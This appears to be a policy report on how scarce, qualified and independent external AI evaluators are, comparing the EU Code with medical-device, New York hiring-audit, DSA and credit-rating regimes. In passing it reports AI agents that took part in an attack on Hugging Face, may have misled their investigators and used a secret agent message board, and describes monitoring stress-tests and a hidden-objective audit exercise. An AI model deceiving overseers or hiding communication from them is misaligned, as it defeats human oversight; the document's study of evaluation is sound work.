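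Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They make up about a sixth of the staff Barnes described. METR can't easily reassign them, because the team's work is kept separate from the rest of the organization. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to it.

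Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

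OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether they have tried to, and whether anyone would be able to tell.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A second assessment, of the company's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
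- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

All four are working on alignment or closely related safeguards, which fall under what the Code calls loss of control. None of the agreements is for testing biology, cyber offence or manipulation. OpenAI calls this a first phase and, ITPro notes, says it wants an ecosystem with diverse expertise. For now, loss of control is getting most of the newly announced attention even though it has no long-established profession, probably because the summer's incidents involved it.

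The same few organisations also appear in several agreements. METR's *Updates* show that in 2026 it stress-tested the systems that monitor AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and examined new models from both before release. According to its website, METR also has a contract with the European AI Office to help with methods for assessing loss of control. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of a Meta model in May and an OpenAI model in July. Counting agreements therefore overstates the number of evaluators. An organisation that has seen inside two companies can notice when one has worse practices than the other, but if its method has a blind spot, both companies and possibly the regulator will share it.

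The pool of external evaluators can also shrink when a developer hires them or acquires their companies. Thezvi mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If Goodfire had accepted, it would have kept its expertise but would no longer have been an external evaluator.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and those who exist can't always use their expertise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She says outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

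Some newcomers are entering the field. METR has hired researchers from top PhD programmes and given permanent jobs to some of its contractors. A rule requiring every evaluator to have three years' experience testing frontier models would have excluded many recruits like these, when the field's best-known employer already can't find enough people.

### What one investigation cost

Investigations can also require expensive use of AI models. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the inquiry into OpenAI's agents after the July attack on Hugging Face used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in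 the OpenAI* (2026), though they had planned on two.

That is at most 18 person-days on site, or about $22,000 of model use per person-day. At METR's highest advertised salary, 18 days of a researcher's time costs about $41,000, so the model use cost roughly ten times as much as the staff time.

The investigators needed them because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending one minute on each would take one person about 146 eight-hour days, not counting the much longer transcripts of what the agents did. At the same top salary, this would cost about $330,000. Human readers would therefore have cost no more, but three of them would have needed almost ten weeks, and someone would have had to find them first.

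TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who thinks the field has far too little human time and is making up for it with "unproven and currently flawed tools". Investigators of one attack relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

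An evaluator without free credits would have faced a bill that a university department would struggle to pay. Redwood Research acknowledges that OpenAI also gave the team unusually high limits on how fast it could query the models, so another evaluator might have had to wait. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access. A small firm with all the required knowledge could still be unable to do this kind of work without help from the company it is investigating.

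AI may eventually ease the shortage of evaluators, but it cannot yet do the hardest part of the job, which is designing useful evaluations. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models are improving quickly at tasks whose results software can check, so they can help experts run more tests, but people still have to design those tests.

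### Governments hire from the same pool

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied how nine regimes in other high-risk industries divide auditing between governments and private firms. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. As a rough first approximation, they estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for this, as it does in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

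Hundreds of staff is far more than the 15 people in the estimate above, partly because a public body also writes methods, supervises private auditors and investigates. The Code's chairs similarly asked for 200 staff to implement the whole AI Act, half of them in the safety unit. If American and European governments hired on this scale now, they would recruit many of the people who might otherwise work for METR or Apollo. The total number of qualified evaluators would grow only if the jobs drew in people from other fields.

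Pay makes it difficult for governments to hire evaluators. Stein and colleagues use salaries to measure how rare a skill is. On that measure, they rate an analyst who audits cybersecurity at nuclear plants as medium, with a salary of $122,000. METR's top advertised salary is about four times as high. Although that is a maximum rather than a typical salary, a ministry would have trouble justifying even half of it under its own pay scales.

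Nationality and secrecy rules further reduce the number of eligible evaluators. The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts was formed on 1 June 2026. TNW reports that at least 80% of its members must come from the EU or associated EEA and EFTA countries, and that no country may supply more than three. That leaves at most 12 places for the rest of the world, including at most three for Americans, although the United States is home to METR and most of the leading developers.

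Security clearance matters most for evaluations involving weapons. Stein and colleagues note that private auditors may need clearance to see evidence, whereas public bodies already have clearances and legal mandates. A nuclear weapons specialist who is cleared, independent of the developers and experienced in testing language models would satisfy almost any rule, but there are probably few such people, and most presumably work for governments already. If a rule let a team meet these requirements collectively, a cleared weapons specialist could grade answers that an uncleared tester had obtained from the model, provided the authorities allowed the two to work on the same material.

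### When a developer finds nobody qualified

The EU Code includes an exemption in case qualified outside evaluators are in short supply. Appendix 3.5 normally requires testing by outsiders who know both the risk and how to test models. A developer may go ahead without them if it searched early (for instance, with a public call lasting 20 business days), promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. Its own team must still carry out the evaluations, and the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

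Some exemption was probably unavoidable. Without one, a developer could be unable to release a model because every competent firm was booked for months, and the few firms in the market could charge very high prices.

A stricter reading of "qualified" makes the exemption easier to use. Suppose a developer wants its model tested for biological misuse and gets four bidders. The first is a firm with two virologists and two model testers. The second is a university virology group that has never tested a model, and the third tests AI agents but employs no biologists. The fourth is a biosecurity firm whose staff all know both subjects, but it has no free weeks before the release date. If a team can combine its members' knowledge to qualify, the first bidder qualifies and the developer has to use it. If every member must know both subjects, the first three fail, the fourth is unavailable, and the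 developer may release the model with no outside test.

An official who tightens the definition of a qualified evaluator to get better evaluations could end up with fewer evaluations. A developer that would rather not have outside evaluators has a reason to argue for very high standards, and it can sound responsible while doing so. The developer also makes the first decision about who meets those standards.

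The wording also doesn't specify how early "early" is or what fee the developer must offer, and a call that offers half the going rate may well attract nobody. Four weeks is long enough to reach people who already do this work but far too short for a virologist to learn it. The Code also has no formula for the additional uncertainty. A developer could respond by lowering the score at which it treats a model as dangerous, or it could only add a paragraph about uncertainty to its report and release the model on schedule.

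As a safeguard, developers must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so officials could ask why each bidder failed. Smaller companies can ask the office for help finding an evaluator. Under its recitals, the Code should also be read in light of its purpose, which counts against interpreting "qualified" so strictly that nobody is left to do the testing.

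Comparing rejected evaluators with the developer's own staff would be a useful further check. The Code is firmer about the expertise of outsiders than of in-house teams, so a developer could turn down a firm for having only one virologist and then run the test with a team that has none on its permanent staff. The AI Office could reasonably refuse to accept a search that rejected people better qualified than those who ran the test.

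### The shortage in medical devices

Europe has had a shortage of qualified assessors before, in medical devices. Most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, which is a usually private organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, required every notified body to reapply for designation under stricter rules.

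The regulation requires a notified body to authorise each assessor for particular tasks and types of device. Someone who reviews a product's design needs a relevant degree and four years' experience with healthcare products, two of them in the design, manufacture, testing or use of the kind of device or technology under review. A pacemaker expert therefore can't just switch to insulin pumps when the pump reviewers are overloaded. This resembles a rule that every AI evaluator must know the particular hazard, and it makes sense for patients, who would not want a pacemaker approved by someone who had never worked with one.

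By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to figures the European Commission gave when it proposed extending the deadline. Certificates under the old rules were due to lapse by May 2024, and patients might have lost devices that had worked for years. In March 2023 legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if manufacturers met certain conditions.

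The qualification rules were only part of the cause. Designating the bodies took a long time, and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. But the episode shows what happens when a tougher standard and a fixed deadline arrive together in a field whose assessors take years to train. Legislators extended the deadline rather than lower the standard for assessors. The AI Code instead relaxes the requirement for outside testing, so a developer can still release its model on time. For devices already in use, such as pacemakers, delay mostly meant relying on an older certificate for longer, but a new AI model has no older certificate.

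The AI Act provides for its own notified bodies to assess certain high-risk AI systems, but not general-purpose models. The rules for designating these bodies have applied since August 2025. Each body must have permanent access to enough staff who understand data, the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements, and enough in-house expertise to judge subcontractors' work. Demand for assessments will be smaller than the term "high-risk" suggests, because developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, may check their own compliance. Outside certification is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need a notified body.

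Medical devices are among those products, and a body that already certifies them can also check the AI in them if the authorities have confirmed that it has the necessary AI expertise. Software that reads X-rays will therefore often wait for the same assessors as pacemakers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products, partly because technical standards and the designation of national authorities were running late. On that timetable, device-makers would need assessors who understand AI in the same year that the last extended deadline for older medical devices expires.

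## Do qualification rules make audits better?

Qualification rules keep people out of a short-staffed field, so they are worthwhile only if the remaining auditors do better work. Some evidence comes from laws that already require outside audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, requires auditors to be independent but doesn't require any specific expertise. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest online platforms, does require auditors to have expertise, though it describes that expertise in general terms.

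### New York's auditors of hiring software

Since July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The rule in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the issues in the audit, but does not require expertise in those issues. It excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either.

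This is less risky than it sounds because the city also specified the calculation. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". In the city's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. By convention, American regulators scrutinize ratios below 0.8 more closely. The local law sets no minimum, and an employer may keep using a tool with a lower ratio.

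Anyone with a spreadsheet can do this, but interpreting the result takes some knowledge of statistics. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The group makes up less than 2% of the data, so the auditor may leave it out, but has to decide whether doing so removes noise or hides discrimination.

*Auditing Work* (2024) reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Auditors who were asked what qualified them mentioned social statistics, software engineering, experience in human resources and occupational psychology. They disagreed about what the job was. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared companies for an audit, advised on reducing bias or certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Some employers had used another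 department of their own company as the "independent" auditor.

A few of the problems they described suggest a lack of skill. One client had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population has one. Auditors also often guessed race or gender from names, though the city forbids this. A competent statistician should have refused to work with such data. But auditors had more trouble getting any data at all. The vendors that build the tools hold much of it, and the law imposes duties only on employers. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit needed, and better qualifications would not have made that vendor more cooperative.

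*Null Compliance* (2024) found that most employers had published none of the documents that the law requires. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The researchers could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could be different elsewhere.

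The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Auditors in the interview study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The tools in the published reports may have been as fair as their ratios suggest, but selective publication makes it very hard to judge auditors by their published work. An employer has more reason to withhold a skilled auditor's report if it finds bias that a careless auditor would miss.

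In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer agency had found one problem in published audits from 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

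DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency's reviewers hadn't consulted the city's technology office or used their own enforcement workbook. The agency has since promised to consult the office, but it declined to investigate all 17 potential violations. The best-documented failure to use expertise was therefore among the officials checking the audits, and a qualification rule for auditors would not have covered them.

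| What went wrong | Main cause | Would requiring expert auditors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers published an audit | Employers decide whether the law covers them | No |
| Vendors withheld data | The law binds only employers | No |
| Companies audited themselves | A loose reading of "independent" | No |
| A client invented missing data | Poor statistics, or reluctance to refuse a client | Probably |
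| Tiny groups produced unstable ratios | The calculation needs statistical judgement | Yes |
| The city missed potential violations | Officials didn't consult specialists | No, unless the rule covered officials too |

### Accountants and online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor every year. Under Article 37, the auditing organisation must have proven expertise in risk management, along with technical competence. The article doesn't specify any subjects, although the audits cover duties as different as handling complaints and assessing a platform's risks to society.

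Accounting firms did most of the audits. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the auditors of eight social media platforms in the first round. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Only X hired a firm outside accounting, FTI Consulting.

A large accounting firm can satisfy Article 37 fairly easily, since it already advises on risk and can employ technologists or hire them from outside. But an audit of how a platform affects teenagers might also need a psychologist, and under the article it is up to the firm to notice that. The firm also provides the evidence that it is qualified. The last page of BDO's 86-page *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025), on X, contains the appendix in which BDO attests that it meets the conditions of Article 37(3).

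According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), auditors examined 19 services in the first year, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that the services still complied with more than 85% of the requirements on average.

It is less clear how thoroughly the auditors checked the companies' own figures. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. This matters because researchers often doubt the data that platforms publish about themselves. To test that data, an auditor has to understand how the platform produces it, which general expertise in risk management may not cover. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025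 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares later reports on 23 services, but KPMG is one of the auditors.

X's experience suggests that expertise wasn't the main difference between auditors. FTI gave X negative opinions even on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, including how X manages systemic risk. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) says this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. In the next round, X replaced FTI with BDO, while every other platform kept its auditor. X may have replaced FTI for reasons other than its opinions, such as cost. All these firms presumably met the same test of expertise, yet they disagreed about which questions an auditor should answer.

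### Who decides that an evaluator is good enough?

The judge of an evaluator's expertise can be the company that hires it, the state or a profession. OpenAI already has some of this power. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the teams now assessing it. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

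A developer has a legitimate interest in who sees its code, and its staff may know better than anyone what a test of their model requires. But a rule that asks only for relevant expertise gives the developer plenty of room to choose a convenient evaluator. It could turn down a virologist known for blunt reports because she has never tested a language model, then accept the systems auditor for the same job because company controls are relevant too, and both arguments would sound reasonable. Requiring a credential would be just as useful to a company that wanted an uncritical audit, since it could hire an eminent professor, give her three days and mention only her credentials in the announcement.

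Officials are less likely to want a particular result, but they may not understand the hazard. If two firms apply to test a model for biological misuse, an official without a background in biology may prefer the better-written application. Asking for a certificate is safer for the official, because if the evaluation misses a serious danger, the records will show that the evaluator was certified.

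Members of a profession can recognise good work in their own field. A panel of virologists, for example, would probably identify a weak virologist within an hour. They are worse at noticing when a problem requires expertise from another field. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a panel of security professionals would probably not have asked whether OpenAI's testers understood agents. Professions also protect their members' work. An accounting body deciding whether accountants could audit a companion chatbot would be tempted to treat users' dependence on the chatbot as a matter of company controls, and its members' licences would make that decision look credible.

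### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

A well-qualified evaluator may still be lenient with a client. Critics of private AI auditing point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how, when an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalties were years away and too small to threaten their survival, whereas a strict agency lost business at once.

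In this account the employee had all the expertise she needed. Higher qualifications would not have helped, because the bank could still take its business elsewhere. Something similar may already be happening in AI. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

Scholl was replying to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wants the government to set safety standards and license independent organisations to verify that models meet them. Supporters argue that an organisation that certified unsafe models would lose its licence. Scholl is sceptical because governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000. With so few AI evaluators, a regulator might be even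 more reluctant to close one. The threat of losing a licence would be more believable if the regulator could suspend it for a single hazard and let the firm keep checking for others.

California's advisers want the state to consider assigning evaluators itself, which would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators improve. That is a fair criticism of a scheme that relies on competition, but competition improves quality only if clients want strict evaluators, and Scholl himself argues that developers want minimal oversight. In practice, a purely random draw could also send biologists to investigate a deceptive agent, so the state would need a separate list for each hazard, and some of those lists would be very short.

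Caroline Siegel-Singh, who also makes the comparison with rating agencies, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund. An evaluator would not depend on any one developer for its fee, though it would still depend on the developer for access to the model. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

Publishing methods and results would let rivals expose a weak evaluation, if the contract lets the evaluator publish enough. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes it, allows OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

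Some of these remedies have good experimental evidence from another industry. *Null Compliance* cites research by Duflo and colleagues (2013) on false readings from pollution auditors. They ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

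The experiment changed the auditors' incentives rather than their qualifications. It made several changes at once, so the effect of each is uncertain. The auditors' work was also easier to check than an AI audit would be, because a second technician could measure the same chimney, while two experts can disagree in good faith about whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous.

### When the best experts have worked for the developers

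Making evaluators more independent can make them less expert. People who have trained a frontier model know where its developers cut corners and which records are worth asking for. They may also own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. The conflict between independence and expertise is greatest for loss of control, since much of the relevant experience comes from inside the companies. It is smaller for biological misuse, because few virologists have worked for an AI developer.

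New York's auditors faced a mild version of this problem. *Auditing Work* reports that one auditor said working closely with clients on their data made audits better. Others thought that an auditor who gave advice was no longer independent. Two pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

The city's rule is sensible. It permanently bars anyone who worked on a tool from auditing it, but bars the vendor's other staff only if they are employed there during the audit. A former employee who worked on a different product can therefore use what she learned. A similar rule is harder to write for frontier models, because developers reuse methods and safeguards from earlier ones. Barring only people who worked on the current model might let an evaluator assess a safeguard she designed two versions ago, but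 barring everyone who worked on any earlier model would exclude many of the people who know how such safeguards fail.

A waiting period is a common compromise in other fields, but AI changes so quickly that someone who waited two years would know much less about the newest systems. A mixed team can partly solve this problem. The former insider would explain how training works and suggest where to look. Colleagues with no ties to the company, who would need to know enough to disagree with her, would decide what the findings mean and sign the report.

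### What the open letter asks for

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, including a former OpenAI whistleblower. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio in a personal capacity. Some signatories work for organisations that would benefit if companies did what the letter asks.

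The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. Four concern independence, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as highly privileged employees. The other, on competence, is that companies should bring in several organisations across the main areas of risk, "each with deep relevant technical expertise", and let them publish how their conclusions differ.

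The letter doesn't mention degrees, certificates or years of experience, or specify who should decide what is relevant. The word "technical" is as ambiguous here as in California's law, so a developer might meet the requirement with four teams of machine-learning specialists. Having several organisations publish their disagreements is a better safeguard than the wording, because readers can see that two teams reached opposite conclusions without assessing anyone's CV.

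To keep evaluations independent, the signatories would exclude organisations that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. They ask evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest but don't ask for a ban on former employees, so people who learned about a hazard while working at a frontier company could still be evaluators.

### Testing the evaluators

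A regulator could learn more about an evaluator by testing it than by reading its qualifications. One method is to plant known faults and count how many the evaluator finds. The Comptroller's staff tested New York's enforcement system in a similar way by calling the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

Researchers have also planted a fault in an AI model. In an exercise Anthropic published in 2025, they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the objective was. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only put questions to the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few to compare kinds of expertise, but the result suggests that an evaluator's failure may be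 due to limited access rather than a lack of skill.

A test with too few planted faults can pass weak evaluators by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an evaluator finds 60% of faults on average. With five planted faults, it would need to find at least four, and would pass about a third of the time. With 20, it would need to find at least 16, and would pass only about 5% of the time. The test should also include models or transcripts without planted faults, since an evaluator that flags everything would otherwise get full marks.

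Whoever plants the faults needs to know the hazard, so this method moves some of the need for expertise from the evaluator to the examiner. In biology, the examiner would need harmless stand-ins for dangerous answers. Planted faults also measure only how well an evaluator finds problems that somebody has already thought of. For example, probably no examiner in June 2026 would have planted a secret message board for agents.

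Repeating an evaluation with a second team can reveal problems that nobody planted. Suppose team A finds 12 problems in a model and team B, working separately, finds 10, 6 of which A also found. A therefore found 60% of the problems B found. If A found about the same share of all the problems, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 probably remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way.

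The estimate assumes that one team's chance of finding a problem doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Two groups of virologists who ask their questions in the same way will tend to find the same problems. If 9 of B's 10 problems were already on A's list, the estimated total would be about 13, which is the number the teams had already found, even if both had missed every problem a model tester would have noticed. The second team should therefore have a different background from the first.

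Repeating every evaluation would double the demand for people who are already scarce. The earlier estimate for the EU Code was 40 tests a year. Repeating one in ten would take 320 person-days, or about one and a half full-time people. If evaluators didn't know which tests the regulator would repeat, they would have a reason to be careful with all 40.
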